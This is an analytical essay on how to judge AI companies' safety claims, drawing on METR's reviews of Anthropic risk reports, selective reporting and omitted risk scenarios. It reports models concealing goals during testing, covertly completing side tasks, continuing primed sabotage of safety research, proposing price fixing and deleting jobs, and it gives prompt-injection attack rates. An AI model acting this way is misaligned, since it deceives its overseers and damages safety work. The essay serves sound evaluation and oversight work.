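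The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers too. Staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule out a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately, because its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of survey answers. Such errors could make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

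The staff's comments were more informative than their votes. Staff said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage itself through ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. An outsider could try to disprove the first claim by finding an ambiguous week-long task that the model completes.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic couldn't have cited those months of use when it published the report in February, so its conclusion was less well supported then than when METR reviewed it.

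METR rates an issue as minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, and critical if it is likely to affect the key conclusion. METR's updated review lists four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones. However, METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical.

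The levels therefore partly reflect what METR knew from other sources. That helps in judging how dangerous Opus 4.6 is, but a reader checking for advocacy should ask how serious each gap would be if the document were the only evidence.

METR wrote one review of the 27 April version of the report and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the tool improvements as "modest", a word used in the survey but not in the report. On that basis, METR removed one significant and one minor issue. Samadi records that Anthropic updated the risk report on 26 May. The expected corrections would make the account of the survey more accurate but wouldn't change the reasoning, and all four significant issues in the updated review concern the reasoning. In its summary of the two reviews, METR (2026) recommends the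 original, which covers the text as Anthropic first wrote it.

An earlier review led to more substantial changes. In March 2026 METR assessed a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company or its customers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that this risk was "very low but not negligible" but criticises the report for making few predictions that could be proved wrong. METR wanted Anthropic to state which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped this objection, one other significant objection and six minor ones.

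The March review also shows why writing premises down is useful. Anthropic had examined eight ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe and argued that each contributed little risk. METR found that three of the eight arguments relied heavily on Anthropic's tests of whether the model had dangerous goals. METR doubted those tests because models can often tell when they are being tested, and this weakened three conclusions that had looked independent.

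Anthropic published a high score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task. It then privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

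METR's independence was limited because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of either review. METR hopes to remove the veto from future arrangements. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review, and METR reworded one minor point in the March one. METR does not seem to have been looking for faults, since METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report more favourably the previous autumn, calling the evidence "reasonably complete" and the reasoning mostly clear.

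### Why "cannot" is harder to support than "can"

Anthropic's difficulty was partly one that every developer faces. Writing working attack code once, under fair conditions, is enough to show that a model can do it. To show that it can't, a company has to consider every prompt, tool and number of attempts that an attacker might use. A model might fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave up too soon or set up the test badly.

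The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding at each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing only failures is roughly:

*p* = 3/*n*.

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 1%, and at that rate an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Longer runs of failures reduce this uncertainty, but only for the task and set-up that the company tested.

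More test attempts don't help if the model is hiding something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that conceals a dangerous goal during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it, though a fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on one ability.

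Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model for hidden goals. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to detect a property, such as dishonesty, from the model's internal activity. In one experiment they describe, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside testers usually lack the access needed to run probes, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to settle the question on their own.

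Companies can better support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous by testing an easier step that the task requires. A model that can't find a simple flaw in a practice program, despite good tools and many attempts, is unlikely to break into a well-defended network. Passing the test doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it means the test no longer supports the claim. This happened with Anthropic's research tests, which is why its assessment relied so heavily on a survey of 16 people.

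### Evaluation reports in 2025 and since

The industry's reports had the same weaknesses a year earlier. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous. Its main complaint was that the companies reported strong results and concluded that the models were safe enough, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

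OpenAI, for instance, published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what result would have shown that they could already do so. Google DeepMind gave scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an older model, which had broken into two of them.

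Stein-Perlman also complained about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on some other research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

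Stein-Perlman acknowledged picking these examples because they were striking, so they show how large the errors can be but not how common they are. Meta correctly concluded that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests couldn't support that conclusion.

A commenter on the post defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that existing tests don't require the long memory and continual learning that real projects do, so even an excellent score might not indicate much danger. This premise is plausible, and a company that relies on it can state it and look for evidence. Anthropic did something close to this for biological weapons in its February 2026 report. It acknowledged that strong test results make it hard to infer how much a model would help a real attacker over several months, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

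Within months of the critique, the companies' argument about biology had changed. By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and they relied on safeguards. They now had to show that the safeguards worked and were switched on, rather than prove that those models couldn't help with a biological weapon.

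Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A test showing that a filter blocks nearly every dangerous request can't reveal this kind of gap, so a reader should treat "the filter works" and "the filter covers all users" as separate claims.

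Companies have also become somewhat better at explaining their results. For several biology tests, Anthropic's February report gives a threshold next to the score. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with help from Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. The score with help was 2.53 times as high, below the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic hadn't repeated the trial for Opus 4.6. It explained that it already applies the stronger safeguards to models as capable as Opus 4, so it saves such expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards.

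Stein-Perlman had also asked companies to say what would change their minds. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive. Anthropic committed to a response but didn't identify a result that would trigger it.

Outside scrutiny has also spread beyond Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies.

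### How many claims have good support

Two studies presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) measured how often evidence supports published claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. It found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

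Those figures don't describe the documents of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Mahule's sample consisted of 68 model cards from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. A volunteer's one-page model card has little in common with a 245-page system card. The study's margin of error, 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure, accounts for chance in the sample but not for this difference.

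The other study, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, is closer to the subject but much smaller. It checked whether an outsider could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only what the developer had released with each claim. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, passed. This standard is stricter than Mahule's, because a company can have good evidence for a claim without publishing enough for anyone to repeat the test.

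Chaudhury found that claims failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to the materials needed to run it. The need for secrecy can justify withholding materials but is a much weaker excuse for ambiguous wording. Anthropic could have described its missing survey answer accurately without revealing anything dangerous.

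## Detecting one-sided selection of evidence

A claim backed by sound evidence can still mislead if the company ran other tests and left out the ones that went badly. Readers can work out how strongly a hand-picked set of results supports the claim and look for signs that others are missing.

### How much selection weakens a result

Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.5. A company names five tests in advance, runs them and reports five passes. A safe model would manage this 59% of the time and an unsafe one 3% of the time, so the result favours "safe" by

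(0.9 / 0.5)^5 ≈ 19 to 1.

A reader who began undecided should now be about 95% confident that the model is safe.

Another company runs ten tests and publishes five that its model passed. Its system card looks identical, but readers can infer only that the model passed at least five of the ten. A safe model almost always passes that many, but an unsafe one also does so 62% of the time. The odds are therefore 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6 to 1, and the undecided reader should be only 62% confident that the model is safe.

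| Tests run | Passes published | Odds in favour of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 to 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 to 1 |

When a company can leave out a single test, the evidence is less than half as strong. The second company published only five passes. Its full results could have been ten passes, which would have favoured "safe" by 357 to 1, or five passes and five failures, which would have favoured "unsafe" by about 165 to 1.

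The calculation treats the tests as independent, but real tests overlap. A model that refuses one hacking request will probably refuse a similar one, so five passes are usually weaker evidence than 19 to 1, even when nobody has selected them. Readers also rarely know how many tests a company ran.

### How medicine measured the missing results

Medical researchers have been able to count unpublished results because a drug company must register trials in advance if it wants to use them to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* explains, the FDA's reviews therefore record what the companies tested, whether or not the results reached a journal.

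Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared those reviews with the journals for 74 trials of antidepressants, involving over 12,000 patients. Two later reviews, *Reporting bias in medical research* and *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, give the figures:

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Unpublished |
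|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the published articles, 94% of the trials appeared positive, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials and found much the same pattern. Journals published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the others. In ten of the published negative trials, the authors made the result look positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or replacing the trial's main measure with a secondary one. Readers could not have discovered this from the articles alone.

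Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2010) studied a subtler problem they called "spin," in which authors publish a disappointing result but describe it flatteringly. They examined 72 reports of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. According to *"Spin" in wound care research*, they found spin in the main text of 44 reports (61%) and in the abstracts of 49 (68%). They acknowledged that spin could come from ignorance or unconscious bias as well as intent to deceive.

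Their method is useful because it replaces a general impression of slant with specific things to look for. *Study Design and Quality of Reporting of Randomized Controlled Trials*, which applied it to treatments for hives, lists several of the categories. Authors might:

- emphasise a secondary outcome, a subgroup, or the improvement within one group of patients;
- treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well;
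- claim that the treatment works without taking the main result into account;
- admit the disappointing result but stress other, favourable ones.

System cards often describe a new model as "comparable" to the last one. The absence of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally safe, because a small test may fail to detect even a large deterioration.

Summaries deserve particular suspicion because they can overstate what the full text concludes, and most people who consult a long system card will read only its summary. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found that the abstract drew a stronger conclusion than the full text in 11 of 87 articles.

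### What could replace a registry for AI tests

No AI company has to announce a safety test before running it, so outsiders can't repeat Turner's comparison. The closest substitute is to check a new system card against the company's earlier documents. If the last card or the safety framework names a test that the new card leaves out, readers can ask what happened to it. This doesn't help with tests the company has never mentioned.

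A public database could make such comparisons easier. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests). For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Outside replication is therefore rare and often gives a different number, though differences in set-up can explain some of the gaps. The database can't be used to find unpublished tests, and the paper leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems.

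Under such a system, a company would give an outside body its list of planned tests before finishing the model, then account for each one in the system card. The FDA can enforce registration because it decides whether a drug goes on sale, and an AI regulator would need similar leverage. Registration would also be easier to evade than in medicine, because a clinical trial takes months and needs patients, whereas a company can often run an AI test in hours. It could try a test privately and register it only if the model passed.

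Registration doesn't prevent slanted wording either. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant main results and found spin in the abstracts of 52% of registered trials and 65% of unregistered ones. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

Someone with access to a company's internal records could compare them with the published document, which is close to what Turner did. Anthropic tried a version of this for its June 2026 system card. It gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether the draft alignment chapter left out any important concerns. In its published verdict, the model concluded that every substantive concern it had found in the internal record was in the chapter. Anthropic thought the verdict "broadly reasonable" but perhaps more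 favorable than the accompanying list of candidate concerns justified. An AI model made by the company under review is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, who could use the same procedure.

### Comparing a card with its predecessor

To find dropped tests, a reader can list every test in the previous card and mark each one as kept, changed or missing. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) tracked how developers' disclosures about training changed from one model release to the next, and recorded 28 gains and 38 losses across 24 comparisons. Totals can hide such changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of an open model, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 had gained three items and lost three others. A lost item shows only that the newer documents don't cover it, and the developer may not have changed what it does.

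Readers can make this comparison for several companies. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between versions. Google, for example, compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3. A changed figure may also be a correction, as in the Grok 4.1 card, where xAI openly fixed an error in earlier reporting.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a result looks like progress. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general use. One of its tests measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic gave these success rates for attacks on a model using a web browser:

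| Safeguards | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| In use when the card came out | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Updated, planned for release | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 but about five times worse than Mythos Preview. With the safeguards then in use, it did worse than both. The updated safeguards removed the problem in this test. Anthropic published all of these comparisons, but a company that published only one could truthfully report an improvement, a serious decline or a perfect score, depending on which it chose.

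Tests can also change between cards. Anthropic replaced the AI model that scores answers in a test of malicious coding requests, and warned that results might differ slightly from those in past cards. It also periodically made the browser test harder. Readers should therefore compare models within a single card, where the conditions are more likely to match, rather than across cards. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) recommends that developers keep test prompt definitions fixed across versions, and report the worst-performing category and the uncertainty as well as the average.

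A result may also come from a different version of the model. Anthropic stated that its results were from the final versions unless it noted otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and compared it with the released versions of older models, so the final model could have been better or worse. Versions can also change after release. One of Google's services, for example, offers a model name that automatically switches to the latest stable version. According to *Silent Updates*, seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but the public cannot confirm that those results come from the model currently in service.

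How serious a failure rate looks depends on its denominator. In Anthropic's coding test, prompt injections against Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario, they succeeded at least once in eight of the 40 scenarios (20%). The second figure is more relevant to a company whose attackers can keep trying. Anthropic gave both, but readers could not work out the second from a system card that gave only the first.

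### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed the documents rather than the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents selected findings from the full report, which Simula lists as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*.

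CAISS found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public version of the model. It found similar practices in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. Even so, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination.

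CAISS also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the card, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Mowshowitz, complained that the disclosure was "buried" there. Anthropic apologised and announced within 48 hours that it would make the safeguard visible to users.

CAISS named three areas of safety in which the new model did worse than older ones: sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and conversations about self-harm. It judged that Anthropic gave these regressions little prominence under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed. It saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the problem industry-wide.

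The card supports this criticism most clearly on prompt injection. Its executive summary states that Mythos 5 "performs broadly comparably to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview" under attack. It cites coding and computer-use tests, in which Mythos 5 scored between the two older models, and an outside benchmark, on which it achieved the best result so far. The summary leaves out the browser test. It also leaves out a test in which Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious coding requests, while the older models each refused over 95%. Both results appear in the body of the card, so Anthropic didn't conceal them, but someone who read only the summary would get a more favorable impression.

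The evidence on sabotage is harder to interpret. Simula reported that AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. In that test, AISI gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research, to see whether it would continue. Mythos 5 continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When AISI let the model start from scratch, it never sabotaged the research. Simula's public article omits this condition and the reassuring result, so the critic's summary is also less balanced than the evidence it summarizes.

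AISI called the increase "noteworthy" but was uncertain what it meant for real use, since a model may never encounter such a record. The findings Anthropic printed don't give the number of runs, so it's hard to judge how precise the 1% and 2% figures are. Anthropic's executive summary doesn't mention the behaviour, and its list of key alignment findings mentions it without the percentages and describes it as neither fully novel nor actively dangerous.

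Self-harm is the weakest of CAISS's three examples, because the executive summary acknowledges "some regressions" in that area. In long conversations, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time (±14 percentage points), down from 70% (±13) for Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance, although Anthropic's experts also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker. When Anthropic added the standing instructions it uses in its Claude app, Fable 5 scored 96%.

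Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Another outside group, Andon Labs, ran the model in a simulated vending-machine business and reported a partial regression in alignment from Opus 4.8. In a competition against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Both findings can be true, since Anthropic averaged over thousands of investigations of many kinds of behaviour and Andon Labs studied one setting.

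Outside tests aren't automatically more representative than a company's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against treating either academic attack papers or company safety reports as an unbiased census. A researcher who fails to break a model has less to publish than one who succeeds. Outsiders can also test open models in ways they can't test closed ones, so they may find more faults in open models even if those models are no worse. When an outside result contradicts a company's, the reader needs to compare the model versions, the conditions and the number of attempts before preferring either.

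Simula's *State of AI in Norway. "Evaluation is what makes us robust"* states the broader conclusion that CAISS drew in August 2026 from its review: companies' system cards "should not be treated as independent safety assurance", and organisations with high-risk uses need to run their own tests.

### Safetywashing

A company can also select evidence one-sidedly by choosing safety benchmarks on which its scores were bound to improve. Richard Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, then measured how closely results on various safety benchmarks tracked it. On the benchmarks that tracked it closely, a developer could report safety progress just by building a more capable model.

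If the correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability is 0.9, general ability accounts for about 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation between models on that benchmark. A higher score is then weak evidence that the company's safety work succeeded. Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, so their sorting of particular benchmarks may no longer hold, but anyone with scores for enough models can repeat the calculation.

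Results on tests of factual accuracy can reflect either knowledge or honesty. A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more facts or because it admits more often that it doesn't know. Only the second is a change in honesty, so a reader should look for separate figures on correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers such tests in its section on honesty, and Anthropic described them as measuring both recall and abstention.

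Improvements that come from general ability can still benefit users. A model that understands instructions better, for example, may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But it is a problem when a company uses scores that reflect these improvements to reassure readers about dangers that don't shrink as models become more capable. Helping a skilled attacker and pursuing a hidden goal are two such dangers, and greater ability could make both worse.

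### Innocent reasons for leaving a result out

The June 2026 card runs to 319 pages, and even Mowshowitz skipped parts of it. No company can fit every result into a summary, so an omission there means little by itself. But Anthropic's summary included a record result on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, so lack of space is a weak explanation for the missing browser result.

Security is a better reason for withholding methods than for withholding scores. A working attack would help criminals, but the percentage of attacks that succeeded usually wouldn't. If even the score would be dangerous to publish, the company can still say that it ran the test and redacted the result.

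Omissions may also reflect a company's habits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that the amount of safety-related vocabulary depended much more on the model's developer than on its popularity. A gap may therefore come from a company's template if it appears in all of the company's cards, but one that first appears with a new model needs a more specific explanation.

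Tests become obsolete when models reach the maximum score. Dropping a test because the model now refuses every harmful request removes good news, but dropping one because the model now completes every hacking task removes bad news. Anthropic handled this openly for its tests of automated AI research. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it explained that its risk decision no longer relied on these tests, but it continued to publish the results.

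If a company drops tests for reasons unrelated to their results, the results of the dropped tests should be about as good, on average, as those of the tests it kept. A reader can check this against the previous card. Suppose that card had 20 tests, five with worrying results, and the new card drops four, all from those five. Dropping four tests at random would produce this about once in a thousand times. The company may have dropped them because the model had reached the maximum score on all four, but then it still needs a harder test of the same abilities before it can call the risk low.

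## Finding the scenarios a report leaves out

Readers can find a dropped test by comparing a system card with its predecessor, but they need a list of dangers from another source to find one the company has never considered.

### Building and using the list

It's best to write the list before opening the report, because the chapter headings will otherwise shape what comes to mind. Useful sources include:

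- rival companies' reports and frameworks, which show what developers of similar models think worth assessing;
- past incidents, which prove that something can happen, at least on a small scale;
- the company's own framework and earlier reports, which show what it once thought important;
- the research literature, whose authors usually have no model to release.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six commonly discussed dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. It describes each by seven characteristics, including intent and reach. Readers can quickly find similar scenarios by changing one characteristic of a familiar one. For example, if a report covers an AI model that damages safety research on purpose, changing the intent gives a scenario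 in which a model does the same damage by accident.

Each entry should name the harm, who or what causes it, and what access they have. "Misuse" is so broad that every report covers it, while no report will cover a scenario with too much detail.

The reader then marks each scenario as argued (the company gives evidence about its likelihood or severity), dismissed with a reason, or absent. A scenario that the company only lists as a possible risk counts as absent.

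Finally, the reader checks whether the scenarios the report argues about affect its overall rating. One way is to imagine a much worse finding on one scenario and ask whether the company's explanation of the rating would have to change. If it wouldn't, the company discussed the scenario but didn't use it to reach the rating.

### One scenario in five companies' reports

Companies mostly test models for dangerous goals before deploying them. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) that a model with largely harmless motives when deployed could later develop dangerous ones, which could spread between copies of it. Mallen thinks this is still quite unlikely with current models, but considers it the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future. As a precedent, Mallen cites the period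 when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

Mallen checked whether five companies' documents covered this scenario. Anthropic's was Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Document | Analysis of loss-of-control risk | Misalignment arising in use |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 system card | Nothing substantive | Not discussed |
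| xAI's Grok 4.1 model card | Nothing substantive | Not discussed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card | Nothing substantive, but more relevant evidence, such as on monitoring | Not discussed |
| Meta's Muse Spark report | Overall assessment | Not discussed |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview risk report | Overall assessment | Discussed |

The comparison is a little unfair to the first three companies, because a system card has a narrower purpose than a risk report. Google DeepMind had also acknowledged a related concern, "goal drift", in a separate safety paper. But readers can't learn from a general paper how likely the problem is in the model the company is releasing.

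Anthropic's report did less well on the final step. Mallen largely agreed with its analysis of the scenario but found that no later section mentioned it, including the overall risk assessment. Anthropic's main reason for not worrying about the scenario was that Mythos Preview wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Mallen expects that reason to stop applying soon. Someone who read only the overall assessment wouldn't learn that it depended on a weakness the next model might not share.

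Mallen had written about this scenario before, and specialists tend to think their own subject is neglected. A gap deserves more attention if several sources independently describe the missing scenario.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the current policy on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the situation as of 15 July. Its misalignment chapter focuses on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't currently plan to release Model 2.

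The report covers the same four dangers as the one in February, though Anthropic now writes of "misalignment" rather than "sabotage". Under misalignment, Anthropic examined eight pathways to harm, which fall into pairs:

- poor effort on safety research, or targeted interference with it;
- hidden flaws in code, or in training data, that would help future misaligned models;
- a model that copies itself out of the company, or keeps running inside it without permission;
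- interference with research at other AI developers, or with decisions in major governments.

A short outside list, marked against the report, looks like this:

| Scenario | Outside source | Treatment in the August report |
|---|---|---|
| People make chemical or biological weapons with a model's help | OpenAI's system cards, research literature | Argued |
| AI speeds up AI research dangerously | OpenAI's system cards | Argued |
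| A model deliberately undermines safety research | Anthropic's earlier reports | Argued |
| People use a model for large-scale hacking | OpenAI's system cards, research literature | No chapter or rating |
| A model causes serious harm by mistake | Anthropic's February report | Excluded from the misalignment chapter |
| Misalignment arises in use | Mallen | No pathway of its own |
| AI causes environmental damage | Research literature | No chapter or rating |

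Some gaps matter more than others. Anthropic's policy is about the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most readers will accept without argument that environmental damage doesn't belong in that category.

Leaving out hacking is harder to justify. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called it "odd, even now, to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models". Mowshowitz understood the argument that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic had to deal with it in practice. Anthropic had explained in February that it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and the work of other teams. It hasn't ignored hacking, which was the danger that led it to restrict Mythos Preview.

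Hacking also influenced the August report more than any other subject, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), affecting the sections on monitoring, data retention and protection against theft. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents of the kind it later examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Yet the report doesn't rate the risk that someone uses Anthropic's models to carry out a major cyberattack, a risk that OpenAI's cybersecurity rating addresses.

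The exclusion of mistakes is easier to miss because it depends on a definition. In February, Anthropic included cases in which a model altered the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". The August chapter covers only misaligned behaviour, which Mowshowitz points out explicitly rules out sloppy code and "honest mistakes". He objects that the failures at OpenAI before the Hugging Face hack mostly involved incidental harm, including accidental corruption of its model training.

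In one incident described in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agents it started deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring didn't cover those agents. So it can't be sure whether the incident meets its definition of misalignment. There is a case for separating accidents from misalignment, since tests for hidden goals reveal little about carelessness, but then accidents need their own assessment.

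### Whether eight pathways can stand for the rest

Anthropic addressed the completeness of its list directly. The seventh of the eight claims in its argument is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and it takes up about two pages. The claim is necessary because Anthropic divides misalignment risk into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately.

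Claims 1 to 6 concern the first part, Claim 7 the second and Claim 8 the third. Anthropic's support for Claim 7 is essentially that it looked carefully for ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight.

Mowshowitz rejects the claim, comparing the eight pathways to questions a student has already practised. AI developers test a model on questions held out of its training, because a model that answers familiar questions well may not do as well on new ones. Anthropic has had time to prepare an answer for each pathway, so good answers there are weak evidence about a danger that takes it by surprise. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for often taking the clearest form of a danger, showing that it is unlikely, and concluding that the danger as a whole is unlikely. Less clear forms may not depend on the same conditions.

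Anthropic has previously made a weaker claim. The summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the nine pathways in the pilot report as "representative". Readers can learn something about the other pathways from a representative sample, but only if nobody chose the cases because they were easy to think of or answer.

Much depends on Claim 7. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and thinks three-quarters of that risk comes through the listed pathways. If Anthropic's arguments ruled out all of those pathways, a 0.5% chance would remain. To reduce the total tenfold, the list would have to cover at least 90% of the risk, even if every argument about it were perfect.

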